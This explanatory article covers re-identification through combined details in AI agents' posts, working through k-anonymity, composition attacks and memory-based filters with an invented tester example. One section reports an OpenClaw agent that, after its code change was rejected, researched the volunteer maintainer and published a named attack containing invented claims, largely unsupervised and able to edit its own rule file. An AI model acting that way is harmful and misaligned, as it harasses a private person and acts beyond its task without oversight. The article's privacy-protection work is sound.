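# How combined details and successive posts by AI agents can identify a person, and how filters with memory could prevent it

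## What does it mean to identify someone without naming them?

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision, now write and publish blog posts, comments and replies. This text can identify a person without naming them, because an employer, a neighbourhood, an age and a username may together fit only one person. The details can also be spread across several posts, since an agent that publishes every day can reveal them one at a time. Statisticians and privacy lawyers worked on this problem long before such agents existed, mostly for census tables and medical records, and most of the terms used to describe it come from them.

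### Names, details and crowds

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, put a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) out for consultation in July. The draft defines identifying a person as distinguishing them from others within some context, so that it becomes possible to treat them differently. Under this definition, a person can be identified without being named.

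A *direct identifier* is a detail that points to one person by itself, such as a full name, a phone number or a home address. A *quasi-identifier* is a detail that many people share, such as age, but that can identify someone in combination with others. The EDPB gives the example of a street seen through a security camera. Many people on the street are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person is doing both, so the two details together single that person out.

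The *anonymity set* is everyone who fits all the details disclosed so far, and *k* is the number of people in it. If nine people on that street wear black suits and someone mentions only the suit, k is 9. If someone also mentions the dog, only one person fits, so k falls to 1.

At k = 1 a reader may still not know who the person is. The camera operator can follow the figure with the dog down the street without learning a name. To learn the name, the operator needs *auxiliary information*, which is anything a reader already knows or can look up and match against the published details. A shopkeeper who sees the same man and dog every morning has such information. *Re-identification* is connecting text or data without a name to a particular real person, as when someone reads an unsigned account of a hospital stay and recognises a cousin. *Doxxing* is publishing information that identifies or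 locates a person against their wishes, such as posting a reviewer's home address after a bad review.

Readers have different auxiliary information, so a sentence that is anonymous to a stranger can identify someone to a colleague. The EDPB's guidance is built around this point. It lists friends, neighbours, investigative journalists and criminals among those whose knowledge may matter, and warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to identify the person. The EDPB also expects AI, especially agents, to cut the time and cost of gathering and combining scattered public information.

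### What European law counts

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) applies to information about any "identified or identifiable natural person". Recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law, treats a person as identifiable if someone could identify them "directly or indirectly" by means reasonably likely to be used, including singling out. Cost, time and the available technology help determine which means are reasonably likely. A text can therefore fall under the law even if it doesn't name the person.

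That wording is still current. On 21 October 2026 the EU's member states agreed a position on amending the GDPR. It would keep the definition of personal data and add an article on pseudonymised data, in which a code or alias replaces the name, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's briefing *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The position is only a mandate for negotiation. Talks with the European Parliament will not start until its members agree their own position, as The Brussels Times's *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* explains.

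A recent case applied the rule to published prose. In May 2020 the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, issued a press release accusing a researcher of fraud with a research grant, without naming her. The release, reproduced in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 7 March 2024* (2024), gave her nationality, her gender and the size of the grant, around €1.1 million. It also said that she was young and that her father worked at the university that held the grant. A German journalist identified her. The lower court nevertheless dismissed her claim for damages, and she argued on appeal that it had wrongly considered only whether an "average reader" with no further knowledge could have identified her.

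The Court of Justice set that ruling aside. According to the EDPB, it observed that OLAF had written the release for journalists, some of whom have research skills well beyond the average. When the case went back, the lower court awarded her €50,000. Wahl (2025), in *General Court Orders Compensation for Damage Caused by OLAF Press Release*, reports the court's view that the public needed none of those details except the size of the grant, and adds that Greek courts found her innocent of all OLAF's charges. A check on published text is too lenient if it asks whether a typical reader would recognise the person, because text on the open web also reaches the best-informed reader.

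### Two different harms

People use the word doxxing to mean two things that should be kept separate. In 2018 a Huffington Post reporter revealed who ran an anonymous Twitter account, and some people who objected published personal information about several of the outlet's employees and their families in response. National Review (2018), writing about the affair, defined doxxing as spreading the personal information of people who had been anonymous. *#TrollTracker* (2018), by the online disinformation research group DFRLab, used the word to mean sharing contact details. By the second definition, the reporter had not doxxed anyone, because the article gave no address, email or telephone number and said only which district of New York the account's owner was in.

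One harm is revealing who an unnamed person is, and the other is adding details about someone whose name is already public until others can find or harass them. The second can be deadlier. *Outfoxing Doxing*, a law review article that argues for criminal penalties, describes a New Hampshire case in which a man murdered a woman at her workplace after finding her personal information and work address on a website. The article also explains that victims who sue under privacy law often struggle because they have to show that the information was private, which is hard to do for a name or an address.

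Counting k measures only the first harm. Once a text names someone, k is 1, and it stays at 1 whether the next post adds their favourite film or the hour they leave work. A program that tracked only k would allow both. Protecting a named person requires a different rule, based on what each new detail would let a stranger do.

### The agent that wrote about a maintainer

The best-documented case of an agent publishing about a private individual involves the second kind of exposure. It began with matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Volunteers maintain the library, and people download it about 130 million times a month. In February 2026, an agent under the name MJ Rathbun, running on OpenClaw, a free program for AI agents, submitted a code change that it said made one operation 36% faster. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, closed the submission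 because the project required a human who understood any new code, and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners to learn on.

The agent then turned to Shambaugh himself. According to its own log, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), it went through his record of contributions, counted at least seven accepted changes of the same kind, and found one with a speed-up of 25%, smaller than that of its own change. It used the comparison to accuse him of hypocrisy, published the attack on its website on 11 February under a headline containing his full name, and linked to it in a comment beneath the closed request. That comment, quoted in Willison's *12th February 2026* (2026), accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

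In his reply, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026, copied in the AI Incident Database), Shambaugh adds that the agent also searched the wider internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. The agent's log records only the contribution history, so the claim of a wider search rests on his reading of the attack. He wrote three more posts under the same title on his site, The Shamblog. In the second of the four, he estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its post. In the third, he mentioned that he had earlier had his details removed from data brokers, the firms that collect and sell personal information, so there was less to find about him than about most people.

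About a week after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously in a statement that appears in the fourth post on The Shamblog. The operator called the project a social experiment in whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so it couldn't reach the operator's personal data, and the operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company saw everything it did. It had instructions to find bugs, submit fixes and blog often about its work. The operator supervised it only through replies of five to ten words. The operator denied ordering the attack and admitted not having read it before it was published.

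Outsiders can't check most of this. Willison noted at the time that an operator could easily have prompted such a post while staying in full control. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that an operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. His evidence included activity data showing that the attack came eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of round-the-clock work.

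The agent's headline named Shambaugh, so this was not a case of re-identification. It still shows that an agent can look a person up, write about them and publish the result within hours, with no one reading the text first. Quasi-identifiers could, however, have exposed the agent's operator. Shambaugh wrote that he had come across a few clues to the operator's location and demographic group, but would not share them because he saw no use in a witch hunt.

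### Between the draft and the public

An *outbound filter* checks an agent's text before it is published, and lets it through, blocks it, changes it or holds it for a person to read. MJ Rathbun's set-up had no such filter. The agent wrote the post as a file and uploaded it to the service that hosted its website, which made the page public. A filter would have needed to check both the post before the upload and the agent's comment under the closed request, because the agent could disclose information through either.

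OpenClaw agents take their personality from a text file called SOUL.md. The version the operator released included a rule against leaking private things and described everything else as "fair game". The model reads such a rule along with everything else and may or may not follow it, and in OpenClaw the agent can rewrite the file. A filter, by contrast, can run as a separate program that the agent cannot edit. The SOUL.md rule was also poorly suited to the danger, because Shambaugh's contribution history was already public.

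A simple outbound filter searches each draft for direct identifiers, such as phone numbers and street addresses. It would have caught Shambaugh's name if it had also searched for names, but a software blog that could never name a maintainer would not be very useful. It is harder to catch posts that identify a person without naming them.

### Four posts about one tester

Suppose an agent writes the development blog for a small birdwatching app. A volunteer who tests new versions of the app has asked the project not to reveal who they are. The agent has learned a few facts about the volunteer from the project's chat. Over a month, it publishes these four posts among dozens of others. The volunteer, the company, the district and their city, Port Ellery, are all invented.

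1. "Our tester found the crash before I did. A day job at Brackwater Optics must train the eye."
2. "No test results tonight. The power is out across Lower Quay, and our tester lives there."
3. "Our tester turned 41 last week and still checks every screen by hand."
4. "The new heron icon is the work of our tester, who posts online as tarn_otter."

The first post gives an employer, the second a neighbourhood, the third an age and the fourth a username. None contains a legal name, phone number or street address, so a filter that checks one post at a time is unlikely to stop any of them. But all four describe "our tester", and the app has only one, so anyone who reads the earlier posts can combine the facts. How much they narrow down who the tester could be depends on how many people share each of them.

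Unlike an employer or an age, which describes a group of people, a username normally belongs to a single account on a given site. The username alone doesn't reveal who holds the account, and a stranger may have chosen the same one on another site. How much it helps to identify the volunteer depends on auxiliary information, above all on whether the volunteer has used tarn_otter elsewhere alongside more revealing details. Shambaugh raised this worry in his first post, asking how many people have reused usernames and "no idea that AI could connect those dots".

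## How do employer, neighbourhood, age and username narrow the field to one person?

Each of the first three posts places the birdwatching app's tester in a group: the staff of Brackwater Optics, the residents of Lower Quay and people aged 41. The tester is in all three, so the anonymity set is their overlap. A reader who knows roughly how big the groups are can estimate the size of the overlap with a short multiplication. The username in the fourth post works differently and is discussed later.

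### Multiplying the shares

The estimate starts with everyone the person could be. Multiply that number by the share of people who fit the first detail, then by the share of those people who fit the second, and carry on until the details run out:

*people who fit = population × share with detail 1 × share of those with detail 2 × share of those with detail 3 ...*

Suppose Port Ellery has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 2,000 work for Brackwater, 2% live in Lower Quay and 2.5% are 41. Suppose too that these details are independent, so Brackwater's staff are as likely as anyone else to live in Lower Quay or to be 41. The first post narrows the field to Brackwater's 2,000 employees. Of these, 2% live in Lower Quay, which leaves 40 people. Only 2.5% of that group, or one person, is 41.

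The 1 is the number of people expected to fit by chance. The tester fits for certain, so k is about 2 on average, counting the tester and one other person. The actual number of others might be zero, or three. Each of the other 999,999 adults has a one-in-a-million chance of fitting all three details (0.002 × 0.02 × 0.025), so the chance that the tester is the only match is 0.999999 raised to the power 999,999, or about 37%.

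*Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) gives the general formula for the chance that nobody else fits, (1 − p)^(n − 1), where n is the number of people in the population and p is each person's chance of fitting every detail. The paper also calculates the chance that a match is correct, which is higher because a guess can be right even when more than one person fits. If two other people fit, a random pick among the three is right a third of the time. For the tester, the chance of a correct match is about 63%, averaged over all the possible numbers of other people who fit.

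Researchers often do the same calculation in bits, where each bit of information halves the number of people who fit. A detail shared by a proportion p of people carries −log2(p) bits, so an age shared by one adult in 40 carries 5.3 bits. A primer from the EFF, an American digital rights group, explains that about 33 bits are enough to single out one person in the world, because halving some 8 billion people 33 times leaves one. Singling out one person in Port Ellery takes only 19.9 bits. The tester's employer carries 9.0 bits, the neighbourhood 5.6 and the age 5.3, for a total of 19.9. Bits make the posts easy to compare, and the employer alone gives a reader almost half of the information needed.

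### When details go together

People tend to live near their work, so an employer and a neighbourhood are rarely independent. If 10% of Brackwater's staff live in Lower Quay, five times the share among adults in general, then 200 people fit after the second post, and about 5 besides the tester still fit after the third. If the company is instead on the far side of the city and only 0.2% of its staff live in Lower Quay, the tester is probably the only person who fits after the third post.

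| | Details independent (2% of staff live in Lower Quay) | 10% of staff live there | 0.2% of staff live there |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who fit after the employer | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| People who fit after the neighbourhood | 40 | 200 | 4 |
| Others who fit after the age | 1 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Chance that nobody else fits | 37% | 0.7% | 90% |
| Chance that a random pick is right | 63% | 20% | 95% |

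This is why the formula takes each share among the people who fit the earlier details rather than among everyone. In the EFF's example, learning that a stranger is a Capricorn gives 3.58 bits, but only 1.63 bits if the reader already knows that the stranger was born in December, and none if the reader knows the birthday. Someone who multiplies citywide shares can therefore overestimate or underestimate how many people fit all the details. Overestimating is worse for the tester's safety, because the tester is then easier to identify than expected.

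In *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs* (2009), Golle and Partridge used 2004 US Census Bureau data on 103 million workers to count how many people shared each combination of home and work area. The data were synthetic, because the bureau had altered where individuals lived to protect them while preserving the overall pattern of commuting. When both places were known only by county, the median worker was one of 34,980 people with the same combination. By census tract, an area with roughly as many residents as an American postcode, the median was 21. By census block, usually a single street block in a city, the median was 1, meaning that the worker was the only person with that combination.

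A typical tract is home to about 1,500 workers, and adding the workplace cuts that group to 21. If Americans chose their workplaces at random from the whole country, only two or three people from a typical home tract would work even in the busiest work tract in the data, which had 166,680 workers. Real groups are larger because neighbours commute to the same places. People with unusual commutes have less of this protection. Golle and Partridge found much smaller anonymity sets among people who lived and worked in different areas than among those who stayed in one. Most workers, 94%, crossed a tract boundary to get to work.

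Brackwater's staff is about the size of an average tract's workforce, and Lower Quay is several times larger than a tract. It is therefore believable that 40 to 200 people in a real city would fit after two posts, as in the first two columns of the table.

### What census data show

The best-known figures on identification by ordinary details come from *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000). Using tables from the 1990 US census, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that 87% of the population, or 216 million of 248 million people, had a unique combination of sex, date of birth and five-digit ZIP code (the US postcode). When she replaced the ZIP code with a larger area, the share fell to 18% for the county and 53% for the town, though the paper's results table puts the town figure at 58%.

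The census tables gave the number of people in each age band in each area, but no birth dates, so Sweeney compared that number with the number of possible combinations of sex and birth date. The ages from 19 to 24, for instance, allow 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. If no more than 4,380 people of those ages lived in a ZIP code, she counted all of them as probably unique, and if more did, she counted none. This rule is crude because when 4,380 people fall at random into 4,380 combinations, the chance that any one of them is alone is again e^−1, or about 37%, yet the rule counts them all as probably unique.

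Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, replaced the cut-off with a calculation of how many people would share their birth date with no one else if births fell evenly across the year. By ZIP code, the result was 61% for the 1990 census and 63% for the 2000 census. Golle lacked the detail about Sweeney's method needed to explain why her figure was 87%, but suspected that the 1990 census's coarser age data by ZIP code was the cause. The all-or-nothing cut-off probably explains part of the gap. By ZIP code, most people are in age bands below the cut-off, where the rule counts too many people as unique. By county, most are above it, and the two estimates are close, at 18% and 15%.

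Hayes (2014), in a column for *American Scientist*, also reached 87%, using a different calculation. If 300 million people were spread evenly over 30,000 ZIP codes, each ZIP code would have 5,000 residents of each sex. If those 5,000 were then assigned at random to the 36,500 birth dates in a century, 87% of them would share their date with no one else in the group. But Hayes points out that real people cluster, and those in crowded places and large age groups are harder to single out. Golle found that the largest clusters were of people around age 20, mostly in university towns.

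Clustering also limits what we can learn about a particular person from a total in bits. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* adds up ZIP code, sex and birth date to 29.7 bits, more than the 28 to 29 needed to give every American a separate number. By Golle's count, more than a third of Americans are not unique on these three facts, although the total would suggest that nearly everyone is. The total describes an average person, and a resident of a densely populated district gives away fewer bits than average with the same facts. Not being unique is still little comfort, because the matching group may be very small. In Golle's figures, sex, county and full birth date single out 15% of Americans but put 44% in a group of five or fewer.

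### A birthday and an age

Nearly all of this identifying power comes from the day and month of birth. When both researchers repeated their counts with less precise birth dates, the share of people whose combined details were unique fell sharply.

| Details known, together with sex | Unique according to Sweeney (1990 census) | Unique according to Golle (2000 census) |
|---|---|---|
| ZIP code, full birth date | 87.1% | 63.3% |
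| ZIP code, month and year of birth | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| ZIP code, year of birth | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| County, full birth date | 18.1% | 14.8% |
| County, year of birth | 0.00004% | 0.0% |

Golle found that sex, ZIP code and year of birth leave a median group of about 200 people among Americans under 50. An age in years is about as vague as a year of birth, so "41" on its own is among the safer details the agent could have published. US rules on medical data also distinguish exact details from vaguer ones. Guidance from the US health department, quoted in HealthBlawg's *OCR Releases HIPAA Privacy Rule Guidance on De-Identifying PHI* (2012), rates the combination of full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code as high risk because it singles out more than half of US residents, and the combination of year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the ZIP code as low risk because it singles out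 about 0.04%.

The agent wrote that the tester "turned 41 last week", rather than just giving the tester's age, on a blog where readers could see when the post appeared. That leaves seven possible birth dates instead of 365. If the details are independent, the expected number of other people who match drops from 1 to about 0.02, and the probability that the tester is unique is 98%. Even if 10% of the staff live in Lower Quay, the probability is 91%. The words "last week" add 5.7 bits of information, slightly more than the age does.

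A 2013 study of about 445,000 public Facebook profiles seems to contradict the idea that an age in years is fairly safe to share. In *How Much is too Much?*, Chen, Chaabane and colleagues estimated that, among users who showed their sex, current city and age in years, 18% were unique and 55% belonged to a group of 20 or fewer. Sweeney's uniqueness figure for town, sex and year of birth was 0.04%.

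The two estimates measure different things. Chen and colleagues counted how many users had each combination of details, then multiplied by the chance that someone with those details would make them public. Only 2.4% of the profiles showed an age, so showing any age set a profile apart. Facebook's advertising tool, which supplied the counts, never reported an exact number below 20, so the researchers treated the smallest groups as 20 people. Every unique case therefore resulted from multiplying by the chance of disclosure. Their estimate suits a reader who can search only public profiles. For a reader who knows the district, the number of people there who are 41 matters more than the number who give that age on Facebook.

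Enough vague details can single a person out. Rocher and colleagues built a statistical model that learns from a sample of records how common each value is and which values tend to occur together, so it doesn't have to assume the values are independent. They tested it on 210 populations drawn from census and survey data. About 5% of the US records that the model rated more than 95% likely to be unique were not unique. They estimated that 15 demographic details make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique, and concluded that 99.98% of Americans would be correctly re-identified in any dataset with 15 such details. A single extra fact can make a large difference. Once they added the number of children to ZIP code, birth date and sex, the model could identify 79% of the Massachusetts population with high confidence. An agent that writes about someone every few days could mention 15 such facts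 without any post standing out.

### What a username adds

If the tester also posts as tarn_otter on a photography forum, a reader can use everything the tester has shared there, such as the view from a kitchen window, a complaint about the night shift, or perhaps a first name. One signed photograph would reduce k to 1. If the forum account belongs to someone else, a reader who assumes it is the tester's will attribute the tester's details to a stranger.

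The rarer a username is, the more safely a reader can join two accounts that share it. In 2011 Perito, Castelluccia and colleagues described a way to measure this rarity, even for names missing from their data, in *How Unique and Traceable are Usernames?* From about 10 million eBay and Google usernames, they counted how often each character follows the few before it. After "sara", for example, an "h" is likely. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that someone would choose the whole name, which can then be converted into bits. By this measure "johnsmith" carries about 22 bits and "daniele.perito", the lead researcher's name, about 40.

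The researchers applied the measure to five collections of usernames, from eBay, Google, MySpace, a group of Finnish forums and their own research centre. In every collection, at least three-quarters of the names had more than 30 bits, which they took as enough to single out one person among a billion. That threshold is low, though, because they put the number of internet users at 1.93 billion, and among that many people about 1.8 others would be expected to choose the same 30-bit name. By their formula, the chance that two accounts with that name belong to the same person is only 36%. At 40 bits, the chance is 99.8%.

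Many people vary their usernames from site to site, so Perito and colleagues also tested whether software could link names that were similar but not identical. They took 10,000 pairs of usernames belonging to the same person from Google profiles where users had listed their other accounts, and mixed them with 10,000 random pairs. Their program considered how similar two names were and how rare their shared part was, so it linked "daniele.perito" to "d.perito" but did not link "johnsmith" to "johnsmith82". It recovered about 71% of the true pairs with few false links, but false links became more common when it recovered more.

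The researchers acknowledge that people who list their accounts publicly may care less than others about being traced. They also couldn't test dating or medical sites, where users are probably more careful. The method fails for anyone who picks an unrelated username for every site. How dangerous the fourth post is therefore depends mostly on usernames the tester chose years earlier, on sites the agent may never have seen.

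### Governor Weld and the list of names

Even at k = 1, a stranger who wants to name the tester from the first three posts needs a list that shows employers, districts and ages next to names. Sweeney accepts in her paper that being unique is not the same as being identified. She later explained in Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards* that re-identification requires a unique combination of details that appears both in data without names and in data with names. Researchers have argued about how often such a match can be trusted, with much of the debate focused on one patient.

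In May 1996 William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, collapsed at a graduation ceremony and spent a night in hospital. A state insurance body had given researchers hospital records of state employees, without names but with ZIP code, birth date and sex. Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the list of registered voters in Weld's home city of Cambridge for $20. Six people on it had his birth date. Three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of the three who lived in his ZIP code. She found the matching hospital record and sent it to his office.

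Barth-Jones (2012) argues in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* that the voter list could not have proved the match. It held 54,805 names in a city of about 99,000, so an unregistered man might have shared Weld's birthday and ZIP code. About 150 to 175 men of Weld's age lived there, so the chance that none of the others had his birthday was 62% to 66%. According to Barth-Jones, publicity settled the match. Newspapers had reported Weld's hospital admission date, his tests and his discharge diagnosis of influenza, and anyone could look for those facts in the records without a voter list.

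Barth-Jones is right about the publicity, but the percentages look too low. They assume that any man of Weld's age in the ZIP code could have shared his birthday, although the voter list had already ruled out the registered men. About 35% of the city's adults were missing from the list. If the same share of these men was missing, some 60 could still have shared his birthday, and the chance that none did rises to about 85%. Rocher and colleagues, who worked from census samples and also did not account for the voter list, put the chance that Weld was unique at 58% and the chance that the match was correct at 77%. If the records had also shown that he had five children, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%.

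None of these figures is certain, but even an uncertain identification may breach someone's privacy. Hayes points out that a court needs near-certainty to convict someone, whereas a researcher who has promised confidentiality breaks that promise by allowing even a tentative identification. The same applies when a volunteer has asked a project not to reveal who they are. A 63% guess could lead strangers to the home of the tester, or of the one colleague who also fits the description.

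The share of people who could be matched to real lists has varied greatly with the precision of the details. Sweeney and two colleagues tested 579 profiles that included birth date, sex and ZIP code, all from the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers publish their DNA. Hayes reports that they matched 130 of the profiles, about a fifth, to unique entries in voter lists, and that the project confirmed at least 121 of the names. Barth-Jones describes a 2011 test for the US health department, in which a team tried to identify about 15,000 patients from records that followed the rules on medical data, with no birth date more exact than the year. Using a commercial database, the team correctly identified two.

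The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* concludes that the data in cases like Weld's were badly protected, and that good protection can work. It also distinguishes restricted databases, where contracts and access controls limit what a user can try, from public ones, where an attacker has unlimited time. A blog post is also public, and nobody reduces a full birth date in it to a year of birth before the post appears.

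Whoever writes a post can't know which lists its readers have. Epstein Becker Green's *OCR Publishes Guidance for De-Identifying PHI* explains that under US health guidance an expert has to consider which sources with names, such as voter records, someone could match against the data. A hospital can manage this when it releases one table to known researchers. Golle and Partridge couldn't predict what data an attacker might hold, so they assumed that if a unique link to a name exists, someone will find it. This assumption overstates the danger from any one reader, but it suits text that stays online while new lists appear.

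The objection is weakest when a post names an employer. Barth-Jones accepts that someone with personal knowledge could build a nearly complete list of a small population, and doubts only that a lone intruder could build one for tens of thousands of people. Brackwater has 2,000 staff, and its personnel office already has a list of them. Colleagues may not need a list. If six people there are 41 and live in Lower Quay, anyone who knows which of them watches birds can name the tester.

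## What does k-anonymity promise, and what happens when releases add up?

A clinic that publishes patient records can't know which lists its readers hold, but it can make the records vague enough that each one fits several people on any such list. Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, turned this idea into a rule that a publisher can check by counting rows, building on earlier work with Pierangela Samarati. The rule covers a single table published once. An agent's blog is more like a series of small releases about the same people, and k-anonymity protects them much less well as releases accumulate.

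### Hiding each row among others

Take a table with one row per person. Let Q be the columns that hold quasi-identifiers, such as age and district. Another column, such as a diagnosis, holds the *sensitive value*, which the publisher doesn't want anyone to connect with a particular person. The table is *k-anonymous* if every combination of values that occurs in Q occurs in at least k rows. In symbols, for every row t,

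*number of rows t′ with t′[Q] = t[Q] ≥ k*

where t[Q] stands for the values of row t in the columns Q, and the count includes t itself.

Publishers mostly achieve k-anonymity in two ways. *Generalisation* replaces a value with a vaguer one, such as an exact age with a ten-year band. *Suppression* removes a value or a whole row. Suppose a clinic in Port Ellery wants to publish seven records with k = 3, and row 1 belongs to the birdwatching app's tester.

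| Row | Age | District | Condition | Published age | Published area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | Lower Quay | asthma | 40–49 | Quayside |
| 2 | 44 | Upper Quay | migraine | 40–49 | Quayside |
| 3 | 48 | Lower Quay | gout | 40–49 | Quayside |
| 4 | 52 | Hill End | depression | 50–59 | Northside |
| 5 | 55 | Mill Lane | depression | 50–59 | Northside |
| 6 | 57 | Hill End | depression | 50–59 | Northside |
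| 7 | 83 | Gull Rock | anaemia | row removed | row removed |

Every patient has a different age, so a reader who knew a patient's age could find that person's row in the original records. In the published version, each combination of age band and area covers three rows. The clinic dropped row 7, which fits neither group, because keeping it would have meant widening the older age band to 50–89.

A colleague who knows that the tester is 41, lives in Lower Quay and uses the clinic now finds three matching rows and can't tell whether the tester has asthma, migraine or gout. No outside list can narrow the match to fewer than k rows, as long as Q includes every published column that also appears in outside sources. Sweeney adds that other kinds of inference may still reveal who someone is.

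The k in this rule is the number of matching rows in a table, while the size of an anonymity set is the number of matching people in the world. A row in a k-anonymous table fits at least k people and often many more, since the table leaves out others who match, such as Quayside residents in their forties whom the clinic never treated. Sweeney had earlier defined a rule called *k-map* that counts everyone who matches. But a publisher would need to know what outside sources contain to apply it, so she settled for k matching rows in the table, which the publisher can check alone.

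### When a whole group shares a secret

All three patients in the Northside group have depression. A reader who knows that a 55-year-old from Mill Lane uses the clinic learns the diagnosis without working out which row is theirs. This is the homogeneity problem, and it can arise in prose too. If an agent writes that all five of a project's moderators have caught flu, k is 5, yet any reader who knows one of the moderators learns that this person has caught flu.

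A stricter rule, *l-diversity*, requires variety among the sensitive values in each group. Xiao and Tao's *m-Invariance* describes a popular version, in which at most 1/l of a group's rows may share the same sensitive value. The clinic's Quayside group meets this rule with l = 3, but the Northside group meets it only with l = 1, which gives no protection. Merging the groups would give l = 2, since three of the six patients have depression, but the table would then list every patient as aged 40 to 59 and give no area smaller than the city.

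Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, used a census database of 70,187 people to measure how much detail such rules remove. With k = 10, the average person was in a group of 45. Also requiring l = 5 raised the average to about 450. It reached about 1,300 under *t-closeness*, a rule that makes the mix of sensitive values in each group resemble the mix in the whole table.

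### Two safe tables that leave one person

Suppose a smaller clinic publishes two tables about its four patients. The district table leaves out their ages, and the age table, published a month later, leaves out their districts. Both list each patient's condition.

| Condition | In the district table | In the age table | After joining the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| asthma | Lower Quay | 41 | 41, Lower Quay |
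| migraine | Hill End | 41 | 41, Hill End |
| gout | Lower Quay | 58 | 58, Lower Quay |
| anaemia | Hill End | 58 | 58, Hill End |

Each table is 2-anonymous, because each district and each age occurs twice. But a reader who matches the rows by condition finds that each patient's combination of age and district is unique. For example, two patients live in Lower Quay and two are 41, but only one fits both descriptions. The posts about "our tester" revealed a neighbourhood and an age in the same way.

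Sweeney described this danger in the same paper that defined k-anonymity. In her example, joining two 2-anonymous tables of twelve patients makes some patients unique. She suggests that the publisher either derive each new table from the last one, so that no value becomes more specific, or treat every published column as a quasi-identifier in later releases. If the small clinic derived its second table from the district table, it could never publish the ages. Both remedies require the publisher to keep track of what it has released.

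Separate publishers have no shared record of this kind. Ganta and colleagues give the example of Alice, who is 28 and has been to two hospitals in the same city. One hospital publishes a 4-anonymous table and the other a 6-anonymous one. Her employer, who knows her age, her postcode and that she visited both, finds four rows that fit her in one table and six in the other. AIDS is the only diagnosis in both sets, so the employer can infer that she has it, even though each hospital followed its own rule correctly.

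The researchers tested how often such *composition attacks* succeed on two census databases. From each database, they drew two samples that shared 5,000 people and anonymised them separately, treating occupation as the sensitive value. For each shared person, they listed the occupations in the person's group in each sample and kept those on both lists. With k = 5, this left a single occupation for about 12% of people in one database and about 60% in the other, where groups averaged nearly 40 people. It left four or fewer occupations for more than 60% and about 95%, respectively. Groups that satisfied l-diversity or t-closeness leaked less, but still a good deal, because two varied lists may share only one entry.

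The database with the worse result sorted jobs into 247 occupations, while the other used 14. With so few occupations, a large group is likely to include most of them, so comparing two groups rules out little. But the experiment assumed that the attacker knew the person was in both samples and could find the right group in each. With one of the anonymisation methods, a simple way of finding the group worked for only about 70% of people. A larger k also protected people better, and made third and fourth releases much less useful to the attacker.

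Alice's employer already knows who she is and wants to learn a secret about her, while a reader of the birdwatching blog uses facts to work out who someone is. Both rule out every possibility that conflicts with any of the releases.

### Making each release depend on the last

Some publishers have to release the same data repeatedly. Xiao and Tao (2007) consider a hospital that publishes every three months and includes the diagnoses of the previous six months, so many patients appear twice. In the first release, a patient named Bob is in a group of two whose diagnoses are dyspepsia and bronchitis. In the second, his group's diagnoses are dyspepsia and gastritis. Anyone who knows that Bob is in both releases can conclude that he has dyspepsia.

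Grouping the records differently wouldn't have protected Bob, because the only bronchitis patient had dropped out of the data by the second release, so a reader could rule out bronchitis under any grouping. Xiao and Tao solve this by adding a counterfeit record, a made-up bronchitis patient, to Bob's group. The hospital also publishes the number of counterfeits in each group so that researchers can correct their totals, but it doesn't reveal which rows are false.

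Their rule, *m-invariance*, has two conditions. In every release, each group must have at least m rows, all with different sensitive values. And for as long as a person stays in the data, their group must show the same set of sensitive values each time. An attacker who compares releases then can't rule out any of those values, and has at most a 1 in m chance of picking the right one. When the hospital prepares a new release, it only needs to check the most recent one, because that release already matched the one before it.

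m-invariance is an early example of a publishing rule with memory, although its memory covers only one publisher's releases. It also assumes that each person's values stay the same. Li and Zhou (2008), in *Challenging More Updates*, pointed out that existing methods handled records added to or deleted from a table but not records that change, as when a patient gets a new diagnosis. Both limits apply to an agent writing about a tester. Each of the agent's posts may also reveal a new kind of fact, which amounts to adding a column, whereas m-invariance protects the same columns from one release to the next. A counterfeit record on a blog would also be a false story about an invented person.

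### How a refusal can give the answer away

A database owner can answer questions about the data instead of publishing tables. *Query auditing* means checking each new question against all the answers already given, and refusing to answer if the combination would reveal something private. In his lecture slides *Query Auditing*, Shmatikov distinguishes offline auditing, which looks for leaks after the answers have gone out, from online auditing, which decides before each answer whether to give it.

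One of his examples shows why the auditor needs the whole history. Suppose a database records whether each of four patients, W, X, Y and Z, has diabetes, and someone asks three questions:

- How many of W, X and Y have it? One.
- How many of Y and Z have it? One.
- How many of X and Z have it? One.

No single answer reveals any patient's diagnosis. Together, the last two answers show that either both X and Y have diabetes or neither does. They can't both have it, because only one of W, X and Y does. So W and Z must have it, and X and Y don't. If the unknowns could be any numbers, such as debts or temperatures, the same three equations would have many solutions and the answers would be safe.

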